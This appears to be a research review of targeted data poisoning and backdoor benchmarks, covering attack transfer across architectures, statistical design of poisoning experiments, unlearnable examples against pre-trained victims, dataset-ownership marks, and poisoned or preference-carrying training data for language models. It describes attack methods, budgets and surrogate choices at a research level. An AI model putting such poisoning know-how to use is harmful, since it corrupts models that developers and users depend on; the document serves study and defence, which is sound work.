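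A poison budget is meaningful only if a paper gives both the number of poisons and the size of the training set, because neither a percentage nor a count is enough alone. In the benchmark's transfer-learning setting, 250 feature-collision poisons succeeded 93% of the time among 2,500 fine-tuning images, but only 14% of the time among 25,000. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 49% to 2%.

How much of a class is poisoned also matters. The researchers searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). An attacker who controls one popular website might supply a tenth of a class. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, that would be 0.01% of all images, far less than the poisoning budgets in most experiments.

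### The rules of the common benchmark

The benchmark tests all attacks on the same randomly chosen targets and base images, so no attack benefits from easier targets. All poisons stay within a bound of 8, and backdoors may use any five-by-five-pixel patch. Most tests have 100 trials.

In the CIFAR-10 transfer-learning test, the attacker receives a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100. The victim freezes a feature extractor and trains a new last layer for 40 epochs on 2,500 images, augmented with crops and flips. Of these images, 25 are poisons. The white-box victim uses the attacker's ResNet-18, while the black-box victims use a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. A developer with so few images has good reason to reuse a network, because the pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for one trained from scratch.

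In the from-scratch test, the researchers train one network of each of the three architectures for 200 epochs on all 50,000 images, including 500 poisons. A second pair of tests uses TinyImageNet, with a VGG16 as the attacker's network and 250 poisons. In the transfer-learning test, the victims are pre-trained on half of the 200 classes and fine-tuned on the other half, and the black-box victims are a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2. The from-scratch test uses another VGG16 as the victim and only 25 trials, to save computation.

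The table gives the published scores in per cent. The black-box scores and the CIFAR-10 from-scratch scores are averages over the victims' architectures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: white-box | CIFAR-10: black-box | CIFAR-10: from scratch | TinyImageNet: white-box | TinyImageNet: black-box | TinyImageNet: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
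| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Scores of a few per cent are weak evidence that an attack works, because networks make mistakes even without poisons. The black-box victims in the CIFAR-10 transfer-learning test misclassify about 23% of ordinary test images. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a random target would get the attacker's label about 2.5% of the time without any poisoning. The black-box scores of 6.5–9.5% are probably above that level, but not by much.

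Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 44% on TinyImageNet and 2.33% on CIFAR-10, partly because the poisoning budgets differed. The 250 poisons on TinyImageNet are 0.25% of all training images, but they all come from one class of 500 images. The attacker therefore alters half of that class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. The TinyImageNet victim also has the same architecture as the surrogate, so this test doesn't involve an unknown architecture. Its standard errors, at nearly ten points, are too large to tell whether Bullseye Polytope or gradient matching is better.

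### Bullseye Polytope against known and unknown networks

In the transfer-learning test, the white-box and black-box victims train on the same 25 poisons and the same clean images, with the same schedule and targets. Only the frozen feature extractor differs, so the fall in attack success from 85% to 8.5% isolates the effect of changing the network, unlike a comparison between two papers. The standard errors are about four and two points, so chance cannot explain the result. The fall on TinyImageNet, from 100% to 10.5%, was just as steep.

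An alternative explanation is that VGG11 and MobileNetV2 resist poisons even from an attacker who knows them. The benchmark has no white-box scores for either network on CIFAR-10. However, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time against the white-box victim on TinyImageNet, a VGG16, so at least the VGG design alone does not seem to offer much protection.

The June 2020 draft contains another test, which the published paper omits. The researchers tried the poisons on a second ResNet-18 with different weights from the attacker's. Convex Polytope scored 24% on the known ResNet-18, 7% on the second one and 4.5% on the other architectures. Feature collision scored 16%, 7% and 3.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred when only the weights changed. The test used only one alternative ResNet-18 and came before the researchers added Bullseye Polytope, but it suggests that knowing a victim's architecture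 does little to help these attacks if its weights are unknown.

Gradient matching has no white-box score, because the researchers tested it only on victims trained from scratch. It averaged 26% across three architectures, with 45% on ResNet-18, which the surrogate also used, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Its score therefore fell by 20 to 37 points when the architecture changed but the bound, budget and targets stayed the same.

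### Was the benchmark fair to the older attacks?

In the draft, Schwarzschild and colleagues called the impressive results of earlier papers largely "artifacts of inconsistent experimental design". In the milder published abstract, they described the older attacks as "valuable prototypes". By then they had added Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching to the benchmark, and they concluded that some recent methods should worry practitioners.

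Feature collision, the two polytope attacks and the hidden-trigger backdoor came from work on pre-trained networks, so their near-zero scores against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch do not contradict the original papers. The clean-label backdoor came from work on training from scratch, so its low transfer-learning scores do not contradict its original paper either. Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues designed for training from scratch, was clearly the best attack in the from-scratch part of the CIFAR-10 test.

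The black-box scores in transfer learning are more damaging to Convex Polytope, because it was invented to attack unknown victims. The benchmark paper wrongly states that the original work did not consider black-box victims, although its overview of earlier experiments lists them. However, the official test gives the attacker only one surrogate network, a ResNet-18, whereas Zhu and colleagues used up to 18 surrogates from six architectures. In a separate test with 50 poisons, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that using an ensemble raised Convex Polytope's black-box success rate from 8% to 22%.

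Bullseye Polytope was also limited to a single surrogate network in the benchmark. Its 8.5% success rate is consistent with Aghakhani and colleagues' finding that the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time on unknown architectures when it used one surrogate. The benchmark and the original paper therefore agree about the attack, but the benchmark's attacker had fewer resources.

The choice of surrogate may also have lowered the scores on CIFAR-10. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) tested poisons for objects photographed from different angles. ResNet-18 was the worst surrogate for transfer to other architectures, and VGG11 was the best. The choice of surrogate cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Bullseye Polytope's poisons also transferred badly when the benchmark's surrogate was a VGG16.

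### Conflicting figures in the record

Several numbers differ between versions of the benchmark or within one version. Convex Polytope's success rate with augmentation is 19.09% in the main text but 12% in the appendix. The 12% figure is more credible because 100 trials can only give whole percentages. Convex Polytope's 37% success rate with Adam is also uncertain, because the appendix's list of networks trained for these tests doesn't include a ResNet-18 trained with Adam.

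The published paper also gives two sets of scores for transfer learning on CIFAR-10. In the main table, feature collision scores 22% in the white-box test and 7% in the black-box test, but the appendix lists 16% and 3.5%. Convex Polytope scores 33% and 7% in the main table, but 24% and 4.5% in the appendix. The appendix figures match the 2020 draft, so the researchers probably forgot to replace them. The main table's white-box scores also appear in the test of different training-set sizes. Bullseye Polytope's scores, 85% and 8.5%, are the same in every table that lists them, so the discrepancy does not affect the main evidence on transfer.

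The hidden-trigger backdoor scored 0%, 4% and 1% on the three networks trained from scratch. The average is 1.67%, but the paper reports 2.67%, and Geiping and colleagues copied the mistake into their own comparison. The correct average puts the attack below Bullseye Polytope instead of above it, though both scores are too low for the order to matter.

A more serious discrepancy is that feature collision's black-box score on TinyImageNet is 2% in the paper but 32% on the results page that Schwarzschild and colleagues maintain. A score of 32% would be by far the best black-box result on either dataset and would reverse the conclusion about this attack. The paper's figure is probably right, because the appendix lists it with a standard error of 5.00. The researchers used that value whenever an attack had fewer than five successes or failures, which would not have been the case at a rate of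 32%.

Gradient matching has two reported success rates on MobileNetV2, 25% and 36%. The difference is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to variation between training runs. At either rate, gradient matching succeeds much more often than the other attacks.

### Later tests of the same attacks

By June 2026, the benchmark's results page still listed only the six attacks from the 2021 paper, without the sharpness-aware attack of 2023. New entrants must publish all 100 sets of poisoned images so that others can check the scores without repeating the optimization, and this requirement may have discouraged some researchers. Most newer attacks have been tested with a bound, victim and schedule chosen by their designers, which is the practice the benchmark was supposed to replace.

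Other groups have repeated parts of the benchmark. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), a paper about a defence, reports that Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 86 of the 100 benchmark trials when the attacker knew the victim's feature extractor. That is close to the original 85%, although the paper describes a budget of 1% of 50,000 images instead of 25 poisons in 2,500. Feature collision succeeded in 40% of the first 20 trials, compared with 22% in the benchmark, but the researchers had replaced the strict bound with a penalty on large changes. Both tests were white-box, so they confirm Bullseye Polytope's high success rate in that setting but not its fall to 8.5%.

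Souri and colleagues repeated the from-scratch test for the two older backdoors with a looser bound of 16. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 2.8% of the time on ResNet-18, 3.5% on MobileNetV2 and 4.7% on VGG11. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded between 3.5% and 5% of the time, so the benchmark's strict bound was not the only reason for the two attacks' low scores. The clean-label backdoor had reached 86% at the same bound in its re-created setting, where the victim trained without augmentation.

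## How much do success rates depend on the targets and trials chosen?

Some images are much easier to poison than others, which an average success rate doesn't show. The average can also be much less precise than it appears. With ten targets and eight victims per target, the true standard error can be nearly three times that of 80 independent runs.

### Easy and hard targets

In a paper last revised in September 2026, Xu and colleagues measured how much success rates vary between targets. They used gradient matching with a 1% budget to attack each of the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set with each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight victims for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to that average. The attack succeeded on all eight victims in 58.67% of the combinations, and it succeeded less than 40% of the time in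 17.44%.

The researchers then looked for a way to predict which targets are hard without running an attack. They reasoned that if clean networks label an image correctly from early in training, whatever the random seed, a few poisons are unlikely to change its label. Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct answers over $M$ clean networks and $N$ epochs:

$$\text{EPA}(x^t)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big\{F(x^t,\theta_{i,j})=y^t\big\}.$$

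Here $\theta_{i,j}$ are the weights of network $i$ after epoch $j$, $y^t$ is the target's correct label, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the network classifies the target correctly and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 networks and 40 epochs, so each image's score is an average over 4,000 predictions.

One study attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, trying each of the nine incorrect labels, which required training 72,000 victim networks. For airplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. For three car images with EPAs of 0.9988, 0.6775 and 0.0275, the success rates were 22%, 90% and 99%.

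The confidence of a fully trained network was a poor substitute for EPA. In one test, the attacker wanted airplanes labelled "bird". Clean networks ended training with average confidence above 99.8% in the correct label for both groups of target airplanes, but they had classified one group less steadily during training. The attack succeeded 91% of the time on that group, which had an average EPA of 0.925, and 47% of the time on the other, which had an average of 0.996.

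The difference between easy and hard targets persisted even with more poisons. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% of the training set increased the success rate on ten hard targets only from 64% to 73%, while a budget of 0.1% was enough for a 70% success rate on ten easy targets.

The attacker's choice of label matters too, and EPA cannot account for it. For ships, the average success rate was 67% with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the smallest single training step on the mislabelled target that would give it the attacker's label. Easier labels usually needed a smaller step, but for horses the easiest label needed a larger step than the hardest.

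### Limits of the prediction

EPA also separated easy from hard targets on a VGG-13, but it did not on TinyImageNet, where the victim networks were VGG-16s. The table gives gradient matching's success rates in per cent, with two rates in each cell, one for each label the attacker tried.

| Target's EPA | VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9.4 and 21.9 | 65.6 and 78.1 |
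| Middle | 96.9 and 78.1 | 84.4 and 93.8 |
| Low | 100 and 100 | 25.0 and 53.1 |

Every rate is a multiple of 1/32, and the reported standard deviations fit four targets with eight victims each. Four targets are enough to establish a difference as large as the one on VGG-13. The pattern reversed on TinyImageNet, where the low-EPA targets were the hardest to poison, but the standard errors are around 20 points, so the reversal could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class are too few for the networks to learn steadily, which would make EPA unreliable.

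The contrast for airplanes also exaggerates how well EPA predicts success on ordinary targets, because it compares the two extremes of a class with 1,000 test images. In a random sample of 200 airplanes, the correlation between EPA and gradient matching's success rate was only −0.144, which is barely distinguishable from zero at that sample size. EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation for Bullseye Polytope was stronger, at −0.511. Gradient matching's correlation may be weaker partly because it succeeds every time on so many targets, and EPA can't predict differences in success rate among those.

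The attacker in these experiments knew the victim's architecture, so the results don't show whether hard targets are also the ones where poisons fail to transfer to other architectures. An image that networks of one architecture classify inconsistently may be classified just as inconsistently by others, in which case the same targets would be easy on every architecture. Or many targets may be easy only on the architecture the attacker used. To find out, researchers would have to compute poisons on a ResNet-18, train victims of other architectures on them, and compare how much the success rate falls for high-EPA and low-EPA targets.

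### Why a clean-training control is needed

Some targets get the attacker's label without any poisoning. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* reports results for 60,000 networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 data with different seeds. One test image got its correct label in only 36.2% of the runs, and another in 60.7%. If an attacker happened to choose the first image's most common wrong label, the attack could often appear to succeed even if the poisons had no effect.

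To correct for this, one can train networks on the unpoisoned data and count how often they give the target the attacker's label. If this happens at rate $q_t$ for target $t$, and at rate $p_t$ after poisoning, the effect of the poisons is $p_t-q_t$. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of control for one bird, using 72 unpoisoned ResNet20s. The control takes little extra compute because clean networks do not depend on the target, so one set can serve every target. Sharing them should affect the statistics little, since errors on different images are almost independent. The two images above were both classified correctly in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the errors were independent.

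Xu and colleagues found that clean training already produced the attacker's label in 1,135 of their 9,000 combinations of target and label. This count must come from more than one clean network, because a single network gives each of the 1,000 targets one label and so could match at most 1,000 combinations. The researchers removed the 1,135 combinations when they compared labels, but they don't mention removing them when they compared high-EPA and low-EPA targets.

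That comparison is still valid because they tried all nine wrong labels on every target. A clean network can match only one of the nine, so successes that would occur without poisoning can add at most 11 points to the average, and the gap for airplanes is 47 points. Most other tests use one label per target, so the rate of such successes on a single target could be anything from 0 to 100%. Averaged over random targets and labels, the rate is small, about 1% for networks with 92% accuracy. The control therefore matters most when success rates are low or when researchers study individual targets.

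In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues report that the Bullseye Polytope loss succeeded on three of 80 ResNet-18 victims (3.75%), with a standard error of 3.56 points across the ten targets. The error would be 1.81 points if the three successes had fallen on different targets, and is 3.56 only if all three fell on the same one. The poisons may have had some effect on that image, or clean networks may also mislabel it fairly often.

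### Ten targets are not eighty trials

Suppose an attack always works on half of all possible targets and never works on the other half. A researcher draws ten targets and trains eight victim networks for each. All eight give the same result, so the 80 runs contain only ten independent observations. The standard error of the success rate is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/10}$, or about 16 percentage points. Treating the 80 runs as independent would give $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/80}$, or about 6 points.

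Real attacks fall between this case and one in which all targets are equally vulnerable. Let $p_t$ be the probability, over random seeds, that the attack on target $t$ succeeds. Across targets, $p_t$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_T^2$. Each run is a success or a failure, so for a given target its variance is $p_t(1-p_t)$. The average of this over targets is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t]-\mathbb{E}[p_t^2]=\mu-(\mu^2+\sigma_T^2)=\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma_T^2.$$

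With $n$ targets and $r$ victims for each, the squared standard error of the overall success rate is therefore

$$\text{SE}^2=\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n}}_{\text{targets}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma_T^2}{nr}}_{\text{seeds}}.$$

Training more victims per target shrinks only the second term. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) uses the same decomposition for language models that answer each test question several times, and warns against treating all the answers as independent.

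It helps to write $\rho=\sigma_T^2/\big(\mu(1-\mu)\big)$ for the share of the variance that lies between targets. The formula then becomes

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{nr}\,\big[1+(r-1)\rho\big].$$

The term in brackets is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the same expression for trials that assign whole groups of students to a teaching method. When $\rho=1$, the number of victims per target cancels out and only the number of targets matters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out the same limit in medical surveys, where measuring more than one patient in a practice would add nothing if all its patients were identical.

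The table applies the formula to the two main published designs. Geiping and colleagues used ten targets with eight victims each, and the benchmark used 100 trials with one victim each. The table assumes a success rate of 50% and gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Share of variance between targets, $\rho$ | 10 targets, 8 victims each | Equivalent independent runs | 100 targets, 1 victim each |
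|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 80 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 9.3 | 29 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 14.0 | 13 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 10 | 5.0 |

The benchmark's design needs a quarter more victims, and its standard error doesn't depend on how much the targets vary. But it needs ten times as many sets of poisons, and it can't separate variation between targets from variation between trials. A success rate of 45% could mean that the attack always works on 45 targets and never on the other 55, or that it works 45% of the time on every target.

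The better design depends on the relative cost of poisons and victims. If a set of poisons costs $c_p$ and a victim costs $c_v$, the most precise average for a fixed total cost comes from roughly

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_v}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

victims per target. A set of MetaPoison's poisons costs more than 200 times as much compute as one of Geiping and colleagues' victims, so with $\rho=0.5$ about 15 victims per target would be best. Gradient matching's poisons cost about as much as a victim, so one victim per target is enough if only the average matters.

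### How much do targets vary in the published tests?

Geiping and colleagues computed their standard errors from the ten target averages, not from the 80 runs, so the errors already include variation between targets and can be used to infer $\rho$. The table gives the inferred $\rho$ for five of their CIFAR-10 results.

| Attack and victim | Success rate | Reported standard error | Standard error for 80 independent runs | Implied $\rho$ |
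|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, ResNet-18, poisons not prepared for augmentation | 32.5% | 12.3 | 5.2 | 0.64 |
| Gradient matching, ResNet-18, eight surrogates | 78.75% | 11.8 | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Gradient matching, six-layer network | 86.25% | 9.4 | 3.9 | 0.71 |
| Gradient matching, ResNet-18, comparison of objectives | 90% | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| MetaPoison, ResNet-18 | 42.5% | 8.3 | 5.5 | 0.18 |

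Ten targets give only a rough estimate of $\rho$, but in three of the five rows most of the variance was between targets. The 900 attacks on airplanes also suggest a substantial $\rho$, because their average success rate and shares of very easy and very hard combinations fit only a $\rho$ between about 0.3 and 0.8.

Even a standard error computed across targets can understate the uncertainty when there are so few of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) simulated tests with known success rates and checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent observations, it did so only 92.5% of the time. In small samples of grouped data, even intervals that allowed for the grouping contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

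The usual interval fails when every run succeeds, as in gradient matching's 100% success rate when neither side used augmentation. The reported standard error is zero, which would mean that the result is certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval as one alternative for independent observations. When all $n$ observations are successes, its lower limit is $n/(n+1.96^2)$. This gives 72% if each target is counted once, compared with 95% for 80 independent runs. For the eight successes in ten on ImageNet, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%.

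Comparisons between attacks can be more precise than the separate success rates if both attacks use the same targets. An easy target helps both, so its effect partly cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference as

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,c\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two sets of results. The gain from giving gradient matching four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one, for example, has a standard error of about seven points only if the two sets of results are unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to five. Readers can't calculate the correlation from published averages, so they need the results for each target.

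### What a sound transfer test must report

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many conclusions about attacks on AI systems come from comparing success rates that measure different things. Their main example is jailbreaking, but the problem also applies to poisoning, where two success rates are comparable only if the targets, victims and definitions of success are too.

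Test designers should draw the target, the attacker's label and the images to alter at random. The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope mostly used one pair of classes each, with 30 and 50 trials per experiment respectively. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated their re-created tests with those fixed pairs, the success rate fell from 92% to 80% for feature collision and from 88% to 83% for Convex Polytope. The drop for Convex Polytope is only about one standard error. Aghakhani and colleagues' test of all 90 pairs is stronger evidence that the choice of classes matters.

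The random seeds must also be new, both for drawing the targets and for training the victims. Geiping and colleagues tuned their CIFAR-10 attack on one set of seeds and evaluated it on another. They urge later researchers to draw new and ideally more targets, because a method repeatedly adjusted on the same ten images can overfit to them.

Showing that a poison works on unknown victims requires testing it on several architectures that the attacker did not use as surrogates and reporting a success rate for each. Testing more targets cannot make up for testing too few architectures. Gradient matching averaged 26% on the benchmark, with a reported standard error of 4.4 points, but its rates ranged from 8% to 45% across three architectures, one of which was the surrogate's own. If these three were a random sample of the architectures a victim might use, the standard error would be about 11 points.

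For each architecture, the report should give how often clean networks assign the attacker's label and how much success rates vary across targets. Measuring that variation takes at least two victims per target, and preferably more. With two victims for each of 100 targets and $\rho=0.5$, the standard error at a 50% success rate would be 4.3 points. One could also estimate $\rho$ from the share of targets on which both victims agreed.

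## Do poisons for whole datasets and for language models transfer better?

Poisons that cover a whole dataset transfer to new architectures more easily than poisons aimed at one image, as long as the victim model trains from scratch. Two studies from 2026 found that most of these whole-dataset poisons lose much of their effect when the victim starts from pre-trained weights. Among language models, ordinary text has passed an unwanted preference from one model family to another, while number sequences have mostly passed one only between copies of the same model.

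### A shortcut that many networks learn

An unlearnable example is an image that its owner has altered so that networks trained on it learn little about what it shows. The owner alters every image in the dataset, typically changing each pixel value by at most 8, and leaves the labels unchanged. The protection works if the trained network does badly on unaltered test images, where random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

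The original method, error-minimizing noise, solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

Both minimizations lower the ordinary training loss. The noise makes the correct label so easy to predict that learning about the object in the picture would barely lower that loss further.

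For example, suppose every dog image has the same random pattern of +8 and −8 added to its 3,072 pixel values. A filter that adds the pixels where the pattern is +8 and subtracts them where it is −8 gets 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 from the pattern. If the photograph's own pixel values typically differ from the average by 60, they contribute only about $60\sqrt{3072}$, or 3,300, in either direction. One linear filter can therefore use this shortcut to identify the class without recognizing a dog, and almost any architecture can learn such a filter.

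The victim lowers its training loss by learning the shortcut in a whole-dataset poison. A targeted poison lacks this advantage, because mislabelling a bird that is not in the training set does not lower that loss. However, the owner of the dataset has to alter nearly every image, because the victim can learn from the rest, as happened when He and colleagues altered only half of the images.

Some unlearnable examples are made without optimization. Linearly separable perturbations (LSP) give each class its own noise, which a linear classifier can tell from the noise of other classes, and the autoregressive method (AR) generates noise by a fixed rule. Neither uses a surrogate, so neither can overfit to one. In *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four architectures trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 images with LSP noise reached only 14–17% accuracy.

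### Victims that start from pre-trained weights

Li and colleagues then tested networks pre-trained on ImageNet, allowing all layers to change during fine-tuning. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, so a low number means the protection worked. BAIT is their proposed repair.

| Noise | ResNet-18, from scratch | ResNet-18, pre-trained | VGG-11, from scratch | VGG-11, pre-trained |
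|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84 | – | 88 |
| Error-minimizing | 16 | 62 | 17 | 81 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 11 | 83 | 13 | 88 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15 | 74 | 48 | 63 |
| LSP | 14 | 54 | 17 | 56 |
| BAIT | 10 | 14 | 10 | 22 |

Pre-training almost completely undid the "transferable" method, which had been among the strongest against networks trained from scratch. LSP gives the clearest evidence that the cause isn't only overfitting to a surrogate. Its noise is made without one, yet pre-training still raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 14% to 54%.

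The researchers suggest that pre-trained features already make objects easy to recognize, so the noise is no longer the easiest way to predict the correct label. To test this, they replaced the pre-trained layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell. They also measured how far the weights moved during training. With error-minimizing noise, the weights of a network trained from scratch moved much less than they would on clean images, but those of a pre-trained network moved about as much as usual, and its test accuracy kept rising.

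Targeted poisons, by contrast, work better on victims that reuse a pre-trained network. This is because a targeted attack uses the pre-trained features to get one image misclassified, while unlearnable examples have to keep the victim from using those features at all.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, studied victims that freeze part of a pre-trained ResNet-18. Accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 depended heavily on which part was frozen. With AR noise, accuracy was only 12% when the last two of the network's four blocks were frozen. When the first two were frozen, it was 79%, compared with 91% on clean data. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 43% with the last two blocks frozen and 65% with the first two frozen.

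Wang and colleagues think the early layers filter out the noise. The noise has a larger share of its energy in fine detail than photographs do, whereas pre-trained early layers respond mainly to coarser structure. In the frozen early layers, the features of an altered image had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with those of the original. The researchers also pre-trained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, to make these layers more sensitive to objects. As they gave the extra classifiers more weight, accuracy with error-minimizing noise rose from 66% to 81%. This fits their explanation, though the pre-training may also have improved the features in general.

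Their experiments do not cover full fine-tuning, in which every layer of a pre-trained victim model is retrained. The column for victim models without frozen layers repeats the results for training from scratch, so the evidence on full fine-tuning comes from Li and colleagues.

### What the repairs achieved

One possible fix is to compute the noise on a pre-trained surrogate. Li and colleagues tried this with three older methods against a pre-trained ResNet-18. Accuracy fell from 74% to 56% with robust error-minimizing noise, but by at most two percentage points with the other two methods.

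Wang and colleagues got a larger effect by also freezing some of the surrogate's early layers, but the noise again overfitted to the surrogate, in this case to its pre-trained weights. The victim's accuracy was 28% when it started from the same ImageNet weights as the surrogate, and at least 45% when it started from other weights. They dismiss the known-weights case as unrealistic, which seems too strong when so many victims build on the same public networks.

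BAIT makes the noise overpower the object. It alternates between two steps:

1. The surrogate trains briefly on images that carry the noise of their own class, with their correct labels.
2. The noise of each class changes so that, when added to an image of another class, it makes the surrogate predict the noise's class. For example, "frog" noise on a picture of a ship should produce the answer "frog".

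On CIFAR-10, the noise kept the accuracy of four pre-trained architectures to 14–22%, but the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim each time. On CIFAR-100, the victims still reached 21–28%, compared with 1% for guessing, so they learned a good deal despite the noise.

BAIT's noise also worked when victim and surrogate had different pre-training data. With an ImageNet surrogate, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21% for a victim pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and 10% for one pre-trained on SVHN. Li and colleagues also computed noise on a ResNet-18 and trained seven other pre-trained architectures on it, including three vision transformers. BAIT protected the images better than older methods, but the transformers were generally more resistant. A victim could also remove most of the protection by compressing the images very heavily, which raised accuracy to 68%, compared with 74% for clean images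 under the same compression.

Wang and colleagues' fix, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, tries to get the noise past the early layers by penalizing noise that gives the surrogate's early features different statistics from those of natural images. They computed the noise on a ResNet-18 and tested it on victims that were pre-trained on ImageNet and had frozen early layers. The table compares the victims' accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under this method and under SHR, which had the lowest average of the older methods compared.

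| Victim | SHR | Shallow Semantic Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47 | 33 |
| ResNet-50 | 41 | 35 |
| DenseNet-121 | 47 | 28 |
| VGG-11 | 51 | 42 |

Changing the architecture changed the new method's accuracy by at most nine points. Pre-training and freezing had a larger effect, since the same kind of noise held a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to 12% accuracy. For these poisons, the victim's starting weights matter more than its architecture. The figures do not show which repair is better, because Li and colleagues let every layer change, while Wang and colleagues froze the early ones.

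### Marks that reveal who used a dataset

Dataset owners can also use gradient matching to protect their data. An owner alters a few examples so that any model trained on them responds in an unusual way to secret test inputs, then uses those inputs to check suspicious models. These altered examples are poisons optimized on a surrogate, and they too must work on models the owner doesn't know.

In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) marked 0.1% of ImageNet with a perturbation bound of 16. Their secret inputs are images of random noise, each with a randomly chosen label. The marks were still detectable when the victim's architecture, size or augmentation differed from the surrogate's, but detection was less certain than when they matched. The tests covered both ResNets and vision transformers, whereas the evidence on targeted poisons comes mostly from convolutional networks.

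The owner has an easier task than an attacker with one target, because the responses only have to differ from chance. Suppose there are ten secret images, and a response counts if the chosen label is among the model's top ten out of 1,000. Each has a 1% chance of success without any marks. The probability of three or more successes is then

$$\sum_{z=3}^{10}\binom{10}{z}\,0.01^z\,0.99^{10-z}\approx 0.0001.$$

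Three successes in ten would be a poor result for an attack but strong evidence that someone trained on the marked data. Marks can therefore remain detectable after a change of architecture even if most of the individual responses fail.

*Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) extends the method to sound recordings, and *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the text used to pre-train language models. The text marks make a model more likely to continue a meaningless secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appears in the training data. The researchers tested the marks on models they trained from new random weights. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, marking less than 0.005% of the training text gave a p-value below $10^{-55}$.

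This is strong evidence that optimized text can carry over to a new random start. However, the method assumes that the owner knows the victim's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads. This is a grey-box setting in the terms used for image attacks. A response also counts if its words are among the model's 20 most likely continuations, which is much easier to achieve than making the model choose them.

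### Training data from another language model

Language models can also pick up a preference from data that nobody optimized. In their 2025 study of subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to favour owls and had it generate number sequences. A student model trained on these numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often. They found that this effect largely required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. By contrast, in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning data from one model family also affected models of other families.

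Neither kind of data is an optimized poison, so overfitting to a surrogate cannot explain why the numbers carry over so poorly. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that imitation pulls a student towards its teacher if both started from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0+a$, where $a$ is small. Their outputs differ by about $Ja$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step of size $\alpha$ that reduces half the squared difference moves the student by

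$$\Delta\theta=\alpha J^\top J a,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad a^\top\Delta\theta=\alpha\|Ja\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher, even when the training data have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ and the argument fails.

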